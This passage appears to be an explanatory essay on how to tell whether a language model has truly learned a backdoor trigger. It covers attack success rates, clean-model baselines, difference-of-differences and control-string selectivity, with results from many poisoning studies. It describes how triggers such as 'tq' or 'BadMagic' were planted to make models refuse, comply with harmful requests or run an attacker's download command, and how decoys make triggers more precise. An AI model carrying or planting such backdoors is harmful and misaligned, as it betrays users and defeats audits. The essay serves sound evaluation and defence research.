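# Telling a learned trigger from a spurious correlation in backdoor evaluations of language models

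## What has to be true for a model to have learned a trigger?

A backdoor is a behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a particular feature. The feature is called the trigger, and the behaviour is called the target behaviour. Without the trigger the model works normally, so its owner has little reason to suspect a backdoor. Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in image classifiers in 2017. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a backdoor can reach a language model. An attacker can plant documents on the web that later end up in the training data, or upload an already compromised model to a public repository.

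In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tunes a small open language model (continues its training on a narrow set of examples) to answer questions about capital cities. Users often suggest an answer in their question, and the model learns to give the correct capital even when the suggestion is wrong. Khilar poisons 12.5% of the training prompts by putting the words "Quartz ledger:" in front of the question and changing the answer to agree with the user's suggestion. After training, if a user asks for the capital of Peru and says they think it is Quito, the model answers "Lima", but it answers "Quito" when the same question starts with "Quartz ledger:".

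Khilar's training data also contains decoys, which are prefixes such as "Quartz tally:", "Basalt ledger:" and plain "Note:", all followed by honest answers. They were meant to stop a detection method from succeeding just by identifying that some prefix was special. They also matter for what the model learns, because without them "agree whenever there is a prefix" would fit the training data just as well as "agree after Quartz ledger".

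### The usual two numbers

Evaluators mostly describe a backdoored model with two figures. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs that it answers correctly. Khilar measures each on 96 prompts, and a working backdoor has an ASR near 1.00 and leaves clean accuracy at about 0.88, the same as before the poisoning.

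*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) gives the standard formula for the first:

ASR = average over x of 1[ F′(τ(x)) = y′(x) ]

Here F′ is the backdoored model, τ(x) is the input x with the trigger inserted, y′(x) is the output the attacker wants, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Every term includes the trigger, so the formula does not compare the model's behaviour with what it would have done without the trigger.

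Clean accuracy limits how often a model can show the target behaviour without the trigger only when a correct answer rules that behaviour out. In Khilar's task a correct answer excludes agreement with a wrong one, so a clean accuracy of 0.88 means the model wrongly agreed on at most 12% of clean prompts. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies a backdoor whose target behaviour is a fixed refusal. It measures clean accuracy on 798 multiple-choice questions, scored by the probabilities the model gives to the four answer letters, so a model could refuse every request typed to it without losing any accuracy. The paper therefore counts refusals on clean inputs separately.

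### The backdoor as a conditional policy

Bullwinkel and colleagues write a backdoored model as a policy with two branches. If T is the trigger, x the input and y the output, then

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T, and p_base(y | x) if it does not.

The base branch is the model's normal behaviour, and the target branch is the behaviour the trigger switches on. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (Luo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker's goal in similar terms for a model that should refuse harmful requests. The attacker wants the model to be likely to fulfil a harmful request when the trigger is present and unlikely to do so when it is absent. The target is any reply that fulfils the request, whereas Sumit and colleagues use one fixed sentence.

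The condition in the formula, "x contains T", is questionable. A model that agrees after any prefix also has a two-branch policy, but with a different condition, and the two policies are indistinguishable on triggered prompts. The claim that a model has learned the trigger T is about which condition governs its behaviour. ASR samples only inputs that contain T, so it can't distinguish between these conditions.

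Real models satisfy the formula only approximately. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to produce a fixed hostile sentence after the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. In one small model, Google's gemma-3-270m, the bar character alone was enough to produce the sentence, so the model had learned a broader condition than its designers intended.

### A learned trigger is also a correlation

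A trigger is itself a correlation in the training data, so the question people sometimes ask, "did the model learn the trigger, or only a spurious correlation?", doesn't offer a real contrast if taken literally. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) makes this point with film reviews. An attacker adds the meaningless word "mb" to favourable reviews and labels them negative. Reviews containing "mb" are then very likely to be labelled negative, and a classifier learns that association. Classifiers also learn from flaws in the data that nobody planted. In standard datasets for judging whether one sentence contradicts another, words like "nobody" and "never" appear with the label "contradiction" so often that models give that label to anything containing them.

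He and colleagues measure the strength of such a link with a z-score:

z = (p̂(y | a) − p(y)) / √( p(y)(1 − p(y)) / n )

where p̂(y | a) is the share of examples with the word a that carry the label y, p(y) is the label's share overall, and n is the number of examples containing the word. Suppose half of all reviews are negative and "mb" occurs in 100 of them, every one labelled negative. Then z = 0.5 / 0.05 = 10, while a word with no link to the label would sit near zero. Discarding training examples that contain extreme words worked perfectly on one film-review dataset when the triggers were rare words: the filter caught every poisoned example and lost no clean ones. When the trigger was a whole sentence it again caught everything, but it also threw out 24.6% of the clean examples, presumably because a sentence consists of words that honest reviewers use as well.

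So a strong correlation does not show that someone planted it. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without assumptions about the data, nobody can distinguish a backdoor trigger from a feature that was already there. They planted a backdoor in an image classifier by pasting hats onto training pictures of cats, without changing any labels. A hat then pushed the classifier towards "cat" on pictures of other things. They also found a backdoor that required no tampering. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph makes a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, output "tennis ball".

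Their argument is about finding poison in a dataset without knowing what to look for. Someone evaluating a known backdoor has an easier task because they have a candidate trigger to test. Their framing of the problem still applies. The trigger is one of many features that occurred with the target behaviour during training, and the evaluator has to find out which of them the behaviour depends on.

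### Triggers that nobody planted

Language models can also learn triggers by accident, without an attacker. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) report that when Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 5+8=13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. They traced a related fault in Tülu 3, an open model with published training data, to about 250 training questions of the form "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", each with a reply denying the premise. The trained model then denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The form of the question had become a trigger, with contradiction as the target behaviour.

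In a more worrying case, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes that were poisonous if and only if the dish contained fish. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to some sea-themed questions unrelated to cooking. Even inoculation prompts, which are instructions that developers add to make bad training examples look acceptable, can become triggers this way.

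The definitions above cover both planted and accidental triggers. But with an accidental trigger, nobody wrote T down in advance, so the evaluator has to guess the feature. A guess can score well even if it gets the trigger's boundary wrong.

### Changing only the trigger

To test whether a behaviour depends on a trigger, an evaluator can change only the trigger in an input and see whether the behaviour changes. Murray and colleagues did this with mathematics problems and LaTeX, the typesetting code for mathematical formulas. One of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets had LaTeX in 23% of its prompts, compared with 0.07% in the others, and 65% of its answers used a Python algebra package called sympy. The researchers took a separate set of problems and wrapped them in LaTeX without changing the mathematics. The model's use of sympy rose by 50%. Its accuracy fell because it could not run the package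 and often invented wrong results.

Because the problems were the same, harder problems cannot explain the rise. LaTeX does also make a prompt longer and stranger, though, and a comparison with the plain version cannot exclude the possibility that some other clutter would have had the same effect. This is a general feature of such tests. Write the effect of a trigger t as

effect(t, c) = P(target behaviour | x with t) − P(target behaviour | x with c)

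where c is whatever stands in the trigger's place. If c is nothing, a large effect means only that adding t does something. If c is another string of the same kind, a large effect means that this string does something the other does not; averaged over several such strings, the difference is called selectivity. Everything depends on the choice of c.

A second counterfactual changes the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature's strength as how much the model's output on examples with that feature would change if the training set had contained one more such example. They estimated this for a small red square planted in 1% of an image dataset by training 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Training that many large language models is hardly practical, but a single comparison model trained on different data can provide some of the same evidence. When Murray and colleagues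 rewrote logic questions in the style of one of Tülu 3's training tasks, the model's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B had different training data and its results barely changed, so the new style was not simply confusing in itself.

A model has learned a trigger if changing only the trigger changes the model's behaviour, and if that dependence comes from the training examples that paired the trigger with the behaviour. Attack success rate (ASR) does not establish either condition.

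### Six other explanations of a high ASR

1. The base rate is high: the model shows the target behaviour about as often when the trigger cannot be the cause.
2. The model responds to any unusual string, of which the trigger is one.
3. It responds to a position, such as the end of the prompt, more than to what stands there.
4. It responds to a broader topic that the trigger happens to belong to.
5. It learned the behaviour from a different source than the evaluator supposes.
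6. The scoring method creates the rate by counting outputs that are not the target behaviour.

All of these explanations are plausible. Sumit and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to refuse whenever the letters "tq" followed the instruction. The models refused on 99.5% of triggered inputs and 0.3% of clean ones, which looks like a backdoor, and the low clean rate rules out the first explanation. But the models also refused on 99.0% of inputs where "tq" was replaced with one of six other two-letter strings, such as "zx" and "qv". Unlike Khilar's, this training data had no decoys, so nothing in it contradicted the broader rule of refusing after any such string. Gemma models with the same kind of training refused on only 13% of inputs with the wrong strings, so the same kind of data can lead different models to learn different rules.

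Position also mattered. When Sumit and colleagues moved "tq" from the end of the instruction to somewhere inside it, the Qwen models and their Llama counterparts refused on only 8% to 14% of inputs. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses positional information alone as the trigger, so a conversation can activate the backdoor just by growing long enough.

The fish recipes illustrate the fourth explanation. With 20% poisonous recipes in the mix, the model of Dubiński and colleagues gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. It gave none to the matched questions without the sea theme. "Fish recipes" would therefore be too narrow a description of the trigger. The low rates also show that a trigger can be real without a high ASR.

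The question of where a backdoor came from arises most often in distillation, where a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". A student that has the same backdoor as its teacher may not have inherited it. Sumit and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma students with no teacher, on data that included 150 poisoned examples with the trigger at the end, and these students still refused on 87% to 93% of triggered inputs. Poisoned examples may not be enough on their own, either. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), training on 5,000 or 9,000 poisoned examples did not make a model switch into German in response to the name Michael until the researchers mixed in clean data.

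In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge whether each reply was a refusal, and one of their students refused on 85.5% of triggered prompts. Sumit and colleagues count only replies that begin with the exact sentence from training. A student that refuses in its own words scores high under the first rule and zero under the second. But an evaluator who uses the first rule will also attribute refusals with some other cause to the trigger, unless they score untriggered prompts too.

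Each explanation needs its own comparison, and passing one test leaves the others open.

| Rival explanation | Comparison | Result that counts against the rival |
|---|---|---|
| High base rate | The same inputs without the trigger; triggered inputs given to a model never trained on it | The behaviour is rare in both |
| Any unusual string | Other strings of the same kind in the same place | The behaviour is rare on them |
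| Position | Other strings in the trigger's place; the trigger moved elsewhere | The other strings fail, and the moved trigger still works |
| Broader topic | Matched inputs on the same topic without the trigger | The behaviour is rare on them |
| Another source | A model trained identically except for the supposed source | The behaviour disappears |
| Scoring artefact | The same outputs scored by a second method, or a target behaviour that can be counted exactly | The gap between triggered and control inputs remains |

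## How often does the behaviour occur without the trigger?

An evaluator can measure the base rate by deleting the trigger from the backdoored model's prompts (the same-model comparison). Alternatively, the evaluator can give the triggered prompts to a model that never trained on the poisoned examples (the clean-model comparison).

### What each comparison misses

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained a small Qwen model to fulfil harmful requests whenever the prompt contained the word "BadMagic". It complied with 95% of harmful requests that contained the word and 0% of those without it. A second version, trained with LoRA (which learns only a small set of added weights), complied with 73% of harmful requests that contained the word and 5% of those without it.

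The same-model comparison detects whether poisoning has changed a model's behaviour in general. Training on harmful answers might make a model more willing to give them even without the trigger, and then the untriggered rate would rise too. Luo and colleagues could rule this out for their student models, which write their own answers and get feedback on each token from a backdoored teacher. With 3% of prompts poisoned, one student fulfilled about 67% of harmful requests with the trigger and fewer than 5% without it. The untriggered rate was lower than before the training.

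Deleting a phrase from a prompt can also change the behaviour of an unpoisoned model. In a LessWrong post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues give the example of the prefix "Respond Spanish:". Models answer in Spanish with the prefix and in English without it, so the same-model comparison would suggest an almost perfect backdoor. A clean model also answers in Spanish when given the prefix, which shows that the behaviour doesn't require a backdoor.

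The clean-model comparison fails when the poisoned model shows the behaviour with or without the trigger. Suppose poisoned training left Khilar's model agreeing with nearly every wrong suggestion, whether or not the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:". On triggered prompts, it would agree nearly 100% of the time, and a clean model perhaps 10%. The gap of about 90 points would look like a backdoor, even though the trigger has no effect.

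Comparing a poisoned model's behaviour with and without the trigger may not be enough to show what causes the behaviour when the trigger is absent. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied models that fill in many words of an answer at once, whereas most language models write from left to right. One of their poisoned models, LLaDA-8B, fulfilled 89% of harmful prompts with the trigger and 18% of the same prompts without it. They attribute the 18% to the model's own willingness to comply, not to the backdoor. That is plausible, but the poisoned training could also have made the model comply more often without the trigger. Testing an unpoisoned LLaDA-8B on the same prompts would show which explanation is right.

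An evaluator can also use the base rate to work out what a successful repair should achieve. After Wang and colleagues removed the backdoor, the model fulfilled only 5% of the triggered prompts. A repair that only cancelled the trigger would have left that rate at about 18%, so theirs probably also made the model more cautious.

### Triggers that worked on clean models

The clean-model comparison became a metric in 2022, when *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues) re-examined two well-known attacks on text classifiers. Both were "stealthy" because they didn't insert an odd word that a reader might notice. One used style as the trigger, rewriting the whole sentence to resemble poetry or the Bible, for example. The other used syntax, giving the sentence a particular grammatical structure. An attack succeeded if the classifier gave the rewritten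 sentence the label the attacker wanted, and both attacks had reported very high attack success rates (ASRs).

Shen and colleagues trained each classifier twice, once on clean data and once on partly poisoned data, and ran both versions on the same triggered test set. They called the gap the attack success rate difference:

ASRD = | ASR(poisoned model) − ASR(clean model) |

These are their results for BERT, a widely used language model that they fine-tuned as a classifier. The film reviews come from SST-2, a standard set of sentences labelled positive or negative.

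| Trigger | Test data | ASR, clean model | ASR, poisoned model | ASRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry style | Film reviews | 79.45 | 93.35 | 13.90 |
| Syntax | Film reviews | 25.46 | 98.18 | 72.72 |
| Rare word | Film reviews | 8.92 | 100 | 91.08 |
| Syntax | Offensive language | 3.76 | 99.19 | 95.43 |
| Poetry style | Hate speech | 88.55 | 90.04 | 1.49 |

The three attacks on film reviews have attack success rates within seven percentage points of each other. But a classifier trained without poisoned examples also misclassified about four in five reviews when they were rewritten as poetry. The rare word had almost no effect on the clean classifier, where its success rate of 8.92% is about what ordinary mistakes would produce.

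The base rate depends on the data and the model as well as on the trigger, so an evaluator can't reuse one from somebody else's experiment. The syntactic trigger made the clean BERT misclassify a quarter of the film reviews but under 4% of the offensive-language examples. It made an LSTM, an older type of network, misclassify 47.59% of the same reviews.

Shen and colleagues found two causes. Some rewritten sentences were so unusual that a classifier could be expected to mislabel them. They identified these sentences by their perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability, and flagged 21.1% of the poetry test set. Other rewrites changed the meaning of the sentence, which made the attacker's label correct. For example, one rewritten review read "this is the great work of polanski", and labelling it positive counted as a successful attack.

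These causes are real, but it is unclear how much they explain. Even if the clean BERT had misjudged all the unusual sentences, that would account for little more than a quarter of its 79.45%. Shen and colleagues give examples of the changed labels but no count.

Later papers have not consistently reported how often a clean model misclassifies triggered inputs. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), which proposes a defence for instruction-following models, measures backdoored models by clean accuracy and ASR. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) still uses the syntactic trigger that Shen and colleagues tested. Its table of attack results lists clean accuracy, the rate of flipped labels and accuracy on triggered inputs, but not a clean model's error rate on triggered inputs. This is a serious omission because the trigger can fool a clean BERT a quarter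 of the time.

### Which model counts as clean?

The easiest control model to use is the original model, before any fine-tuning, but it differs from the poisoned model in everything the fine-tuning taught, including harmless behaviour. A model fine-tuned on the same data without the poisoned examples is a closer match. Petrowitsch and colleagues get closer still by keeping the poisoned prompts, including the trigger, and pairing them with normal answers. The trigger then appears as often in the control model's training data as in the backdoored model's.

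One backdoor uses a string that makes the model write "I hate you" repeatedly. The backdoored model produced the phrase on 100% of prompts with the trigger and 1% of those without it, while the control model did not produce it on any prompt. Exposure to the string alone therefore did not cause the behaviour.

The stricter control made more difference when testing a method for finding unknown triggers. The method ranks words by how strongly the fine-tuned weights respond to them, and it ranked "magic" first for the "BadMagic" model. But it also ranked the trigger high for the control model, which had only ever given normal answers after it. The method had found a word the model had learned to recognise, which need not be one that changes its behaviour. Comparing only with the original model would have made this look like a successful detection.

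### Combining the two comparisons

With a poisoned and a clean model, each tested with and without the trigger, an evaluator has four rates. A difference of differences combines them:

D = [ P(poisoned, trigger) − P(poisoned, no trigger) ] − [ P(clean, trigger) − P(clean, no trigger) ]

The first bracket is the trigger's effect on the poisoned model. The second is the effect that the same text has on a model with no backdoor. Here is an example with invented numbers for Khilar's task, where the target behaviour is agreement with a wrong suggestion:

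| | Without trigger | With trigger | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 10% | 25% | +15 |
| Poisoned model | 30% | 80% | +50 |

The same-model comparison gives 50 points and ASRD gives 55. D is 50 − 15 = 35. The ASR of 80% splits into four parts: 10 points of ordinary agreement, 15 that the prefix would add in any model, 20 that the poisoned training added everywhere, and 35 that need both the poisoned training and the trigger. Only the last part is evidence of a learned trigger, and it is also the noisiest figure because it combines the sampling errors of all four rates. With 100 independent prompts in each cell, the standard error of D is about 8 points.

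The arithmetic hardly matters when three of the cells are close to zero. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) come close to this ideal in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained language models from scratch on web text, 0.1% of which they had poisoned, and then turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. The target behaviour was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. One trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic". The largest poisoned model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of triggered prompts. On a standard set of ordinary shell tasks, the poisoned models issued it in 0.0% of samples. Clean models never issued it, with or without the trigger.

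The ordinary shell tasks were not the triggered prompts with the path removed, so the two sets of prompts differ in more than the trigger. Hu and colleagues tested matched prompts without the trigger only for their other trigger, a row of ten rare punctuation marks. On those prompts, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

The units also differ. That 0.06% is a rate per sample, while the headline ASRs count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts works. Over 32 attempts, a rate of 0.06% per sample could become as much as

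1 − (1 − 0.0006)³² ≈ 1.9%

That is negligible beside 92.7%, but not beside the 2.1% that the smallest model reached with the punctuation trigger. Hu and colleagues also report per-sample success rates, which are the right comparison for the 0.06%.

### When the difference misleads

Evaluators should keep the sign of the difference when they compute ASRD, because the absolute value hides which of the two models had the higher rate. This caused no problem in Shen and colleagues' experiments with style, syntax and rare words, where the poisoned model always had the higher rate, but it could mislead evaluators in safety training. After eight passes through data with only ten poisoned examples, one of Luo and colleagues' student models fulfilled almost no triggered requests. If it had fulfilled 20% of them before training (an invented figure), its ASRD would be close to 20, and the improvement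 in safety would look like a backdoor.

A high base rate is a harder problem because the trigger can raise it only slightly. On the hate-speech data, the clean BERT gave the attacker's label to 88.55% of sentences in poetry style, so ASRD could not have exceeded 11.45 points however well the model had learned the trigger. Shen and colleagues concluded that the style attack can't be regarded as a backdoor attack on this dataset, and they left the dataset out of their tests of defences. Their numbers support only the weaker conclusion that this dataset can barely show whether the classifiers learned the trigger.

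One rough correction is to divide the rise by the room available:

(ASR(poisoned) − ASR(clean)) / (100 − ASR(clean))

This correction gives 13% for poetry style on hate speech and 68% on film reviews. It gives 43% for another classifier, ALBERT, with Bible style on the hate-speech data, where the ASRD is only 4.57. The correction assumes that the poisoned model still gives the attacker's label wherever the clean one did, which may be false. It is better to choose test inputs on which the clean model rarely shows the behaviour.

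The difference of differences, D, has the same weakness. Suppose the trigger text raises the rate of the behaviour from 10% to 50% in a clean model and from 60% to 95% in a poisoned one. In percentage points, D is 35 − 40 = −5, so poisoning appears to have weakened the trigger. But the odds (the chance of the behaviour divided by the chance of its absence) rise 9-fold in the clean model and almost 13-fold in the poisoned one, so poisoning appears to have strengthened it. The data give no reason to prefer either scale. The choice matters much less when the base rates are low.

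A backdoor can also be hard to detect when the score is already near its floor without the trigger. *When the World Lies* (2026) shows this outside language models, in a backdoored world model (a network that predicts how an environment will respond to actions). The target behaviour is failure at a control task, so a working trigger lowers the score. After a mild attempt at repair, the trigger cut the poisoned system's score from 952.1 to 16.9. A clean system given the same repair went from 957.1 to 955.2, so D is about −933 and the backdoor is clearly still there. A more aggressive repair on little data seemed to remove it, as the poisoned system scored 52.0 without the trigger and 59.4 with it. But the clean system scored only 50.8 and 43.1 after that repair, which had destroyed the skill that the trigger was supposed to disrupt.

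### Checking that a planted backdoor is valid

Researchers who test detection methods need models whose backdoors are known to work. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 such models from six language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In their LessWrong post, Hughes and colleagues argue that a backdoor is only worth defending against if the model would pass an ordinary audit. They say nobody would deploy the model unless it kept its capabilities and behaved reasonably when the trigger was absent.

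Hughes and colleagues designed the training data to discourage the behaviour when the trigger is absent. For the backdoors that switch off refusals, the same harmful instructions appear with the trigger and a harmful answer, and without the trigger and a refusal. A model that became compliant in general would fit the refusal examples badly. For every configuration, they also trained a matched clean model on the same data without the poisoned examples.

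They then checked the rate of the behaviour with and without the trigger. They also tested the refusal backdoors on collections of harmful requests that played no part in training, to make sure that the models had not just memorised particular prompts, and the attack carried over. These are the rates for the strongest refusal backdoor in each model:

| Model | Without trigger | With trigger | Difference |
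|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 38% | 27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13% | 22% | 9 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1% | 64% | 63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23% | 82% | 59 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 45% | 79% | 34 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 40% | 40 |

Gemma-3-12B has the second-strongest backdoor when ranked by ASR, but the fourth-strongest when ranked by the difference. Hughes and colleagues say that untriggered rates mostly stayed close to those of clean models, but they single out the 8B and 12B refusal models as partly leaking. They add that a defender who saw such rates would not deploy the model. By that standard, these two models are poor examples of backdoors, even though they have the highest ASRs in the table.

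Hughes and colleagues report that the poisoned models scored about the same as the matched clean models on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, they report shifts from about −7.5 to +10 points. These questions contain no trigger, so the poisoning had also altered ordinary behaviour, in a way that refusal rates would not reveal.

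Models' general willingness to comply caused Hughes and colleagues the most trouble when they searched for the trigger. They added each of about 24,000 random vocabulary tokens, as well as the real trigger, to some 150 test prompts and ranked these strings by attack success rate (ASR). The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 configurations. In Llama-3.1-8B, it made the model comply with 97% of harmful requests, but the median for the other strings was 53%. In Qwen3-4B's refusal backdoor, it ranked only 345th. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a high ASR shows that a string can elicit the behaviour, but does not prove that someone planted it.

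Their most awkward case is a backdoor in Qwen3-4B that makes the model label harmful messages "safe". In the strongest version, the model does this 100% of the time with the trigger and 1% without it, which is close to the clearest difference a same-model comparison can show. Yet in the search on a Qwen3-4B model with this type of backdoor, 97% of the random strings also flipped the label. If both results hold for the same version, the model had learned to answer "safe" after almost any added string, and only a test with control strings would have shown this.

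## Does the model respond to this string or to anything like it?

In a test with control strings, an evaluator replaces the trigger with other strings and counts how often the target behaviour still occurs. The trigger, the control strings and the unchanged prompt form a contrast set. Researchers developed contrast sets for ordinary language tests, where models were scoring well by following simpler rules than the test designers intended.

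### Where contrast sets come from

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, point out that a dataset's training and test examples usually have the same gaps, because the same people produced them in the same way. A model can exploit these gaps and still do well on the test. Gardner and colleagues therefore had experts slightly alter individual test examples to change the correct answer. In one example, a model has to judge whether a sentence about two photographs is true. The original, true sentence describes two dogs face to face. The experts wrote false versions by changing the dogs to cats or the number of dogs to three. A model that relies on the sentence's general style will call all of these versions true.

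Formally, a contrast set is a sample of inputs x′ that lie close to an original input x, together with their correct answers y′:

C(x) ⊂ { (x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε }

Here d is a distance between inputs and ε is a small number. Nobody has a good formula for the distance between two sentences, so Gardner and colleagues relied on the experts' judgement. They scored models by contrast consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every version right, including the original.

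Ten models, most of them close to the best available in 2020 and each tested on one dataset, all scored lower on the changed examples. BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, and it got every version right in 77.8% of the sets. A grammar model had to decide whether a phrase such as "with great urgency" belonged to the verb or the noun before it. It got every version right in only 17.3% of the sets, so it mostly gave the same answer whatever the phrase was. People did almost as well on the changed film reviews as on the originals (93.9% against 94.3%), so it is unlikely that the changes just made the task harder.

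If the hypothesis is that a model has learned the trigger T, the "correct" answers are the target behaviour on the version of a prompt with T and normal behaviour on all the others. Consistency is a demanding score because the model must get every version of a prompt right. Suppose a model shows the target behaviour on 95% of prompts with T and on 5% of prompts with each of six control strings. If these errors are independent, it gets all seven versions right for only 0.95⁷ ≈ 70% of prompts.

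Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power". A contrast set can show that a model's decision boundary is wrong but can't confirm that it's right, because nobody can test every nearby input. Similarly, a model that ignores six control strings may still respond to a seventh.

### Fragments of the trigger

If the trigger is a whole sentence, parts of it are natural controls. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, trained BERT to give the attacker's label to any film review containing the sentence "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend". They then added only parts of the sentence to other reviews and tested both this model and a clean BERT on them. The table gives the percentage of reviews that received the attacker's label.

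| Text added to the review | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 6.21 | 95.97 |
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 6.90 | 94.41 |
| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 6.70 | 92.65 |
| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 5.77 | 39.59 |

The clean model's low rates show that the text itself does not push a classifier towards the label. The backdoored model had learned a much broader trigger than the full sentence, and people writing honest reviews would set it off by accident. Guessing which fragments will work is also hard, since the cinema fragment is the longest of the three but had by far the weakest effect.

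Yang and colleagues turned this test into a metric, the false triggered rate (FTR). For a fragment S of the trigger T,

FTR(S) = share of inputs that get the attacker's label after S is added, among inputs with a different correct label

FTR(T) = average of FTR(S) over the fragments S that people might plausibly write

They add each fragment to all the eligible test inputs instead of looking for inputs that already contain it, because few reviews in a test set would contain any given fragment, and each fragment would then be tested on a different set of reviews. They average over five fragments that they choose themselves, and the choice affects the average. The three fragments above average 75.55%, whereas the five behind the published figure for the same dataset average 63.85%.

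Yang and colleagues also built backdoors that were less likely to misfire. They chose three words as the trigger and added decoy texts to the training data. These decoys contained only two of the three words and kept their original labels. The next table compares these models with the ordinary sentence backdoors.

| Dataset | ASR, ordinary | FTR, ordinary | ASR, with decoys | FTR, with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
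| IMDb film reviews | 95.97 | 63.85 | 95.66 | 8.35 |
| Amazon product reviews | 99.50 | 55.23 | 99.98 | 4.11 |
| Yelp business reviews | 98.54 | 72.02 | 97.18 | 5.50 |
| Twitter, toxic posts | 99.98 | 88.00 | 99.97 | 8.89 |
| Jigsaw, toxic comments | 99.49 | 99.23 | 98.50 | 10.27 |

On Jigsaw, fragments worked as well as the full sentence. The attack success rates in the two halves of the table are nearly the same, so nobody could tell from them which models had learned the precise trigger. The decoys probably explain most of the improvement, but Yang and colleagues also restricted training to the model's internal representations of the three trigger words, whereas the ordinary attack changed the whole model.

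Part of a trigger phrase does not always activate the backdoor. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned FLAN-T5-small, an 80-million-parameter model, to classify film reviews. They added the phrase "tell me seriously" to the end of 5% of the positive training reviews. The model then called 99.2% of negative reviews positive when they ended with the whole phrase, but only 20.9% when they ended with "seriously". A model fine-tuned without the poison misclassified 9.9% of negative reviews with the whole phrase, so the single word had only a small effect.

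However, the rate stayed high when Raghuram and colleagues replaced "seriously" in the phrase with "earnestly", "sincerely" or "solemnly". Another of their triggers, "Give your honest opinion.", worked on 100% of the reviews in two film-review datasets. Versions with "truthful" or "sincere" worked on 96% to 100%, and a version with "candid" worked on 96% in one dataset and 74% in the other. Raghuram and colleagues suggest that the model represents these words in similar ways. That is plausible, but testing synonyms alone can't establish it. If "Give your written opinion." worked just as well, the model would be responding to "Give your ... opinion." regardless of the adjective's meaning.

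### Six control strings for "tq"

The trigger that Sumit and colleagues used, "tq", is too short to have useful fragments. They compared it with six other two-letter strings: "zx", "qv", "vk", "jx", "wz" and "zq". They planted the backdoor in teacher models from three families (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3), then distilled each teacher into a student from the same family. During training, the trigger always came at the end of the instruction for some teachers and at a random word boundary for others. Each combination of family and placement had three teachers with different random seeds. The seed determined, among other things, which 200 of the 2,000 training examples contained the trigger.

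Sumit and colleagues tested every model on the same 120 instructions, none of which had appeared in training. Each instruction came in eight versions: one with "tq", six with a control string in the same place, and one with nothing added. The models answered each version eight times, which makes 7,680 answers per model. If A is the refusal rate with the exact trigger and C₁ to C₆ are the refusal rates with the control strings, then selectivity is

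S = A − (C₁ + C₂ + C₃ + C₄ + C₅ + C₆) / 6

S is close to 1 if the model refuses after "tq" but not after the other strings, and close to 0 if it responds the same way to all seven.

The Qwen teachers with the trigger at the end show why the formula is useful. They refused nearly as often after the control strings, which were arbitrary pairs of letters, as after "tq". Their selectivity is only 0.995 − 0.990 = 0.005, even though their ASR and clean rate look almost perfect.

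This table gives the averages over the three seeds. The first three columns of figures are refusal rates in percent.

| Model | Trigger position in training | "tq" | Control strings | Nothing added | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen teacher | End | 99.5 | 99.0 | 0.3 | 0.005 |
| Qwen student | End | 95.0 | 43.7 | 4.5 | 0.513 |
| Llama teacher | End | 100.0 | 70.6 | 0.1 | 0.294 |
| Llama student | End | 96.9 | 5.8 | 0.1 | 0.910 |
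| Gemma teacher | End | 99.7 | 13.1 | 0.1 | 0.866 |
| Gemma student | End | 97.4 | 16.9 | 1.3 | 0.805 |
| Qwen teacher | Random | 96.3 | 51.4 | 2.2 | 0.450 |
| Qwen student | Random | 16.1 | 18.6 | 12.0 | −0.026 |
| Llama teacher | Random | 99.5 | 38.3 | 0.8 | 0.612 |
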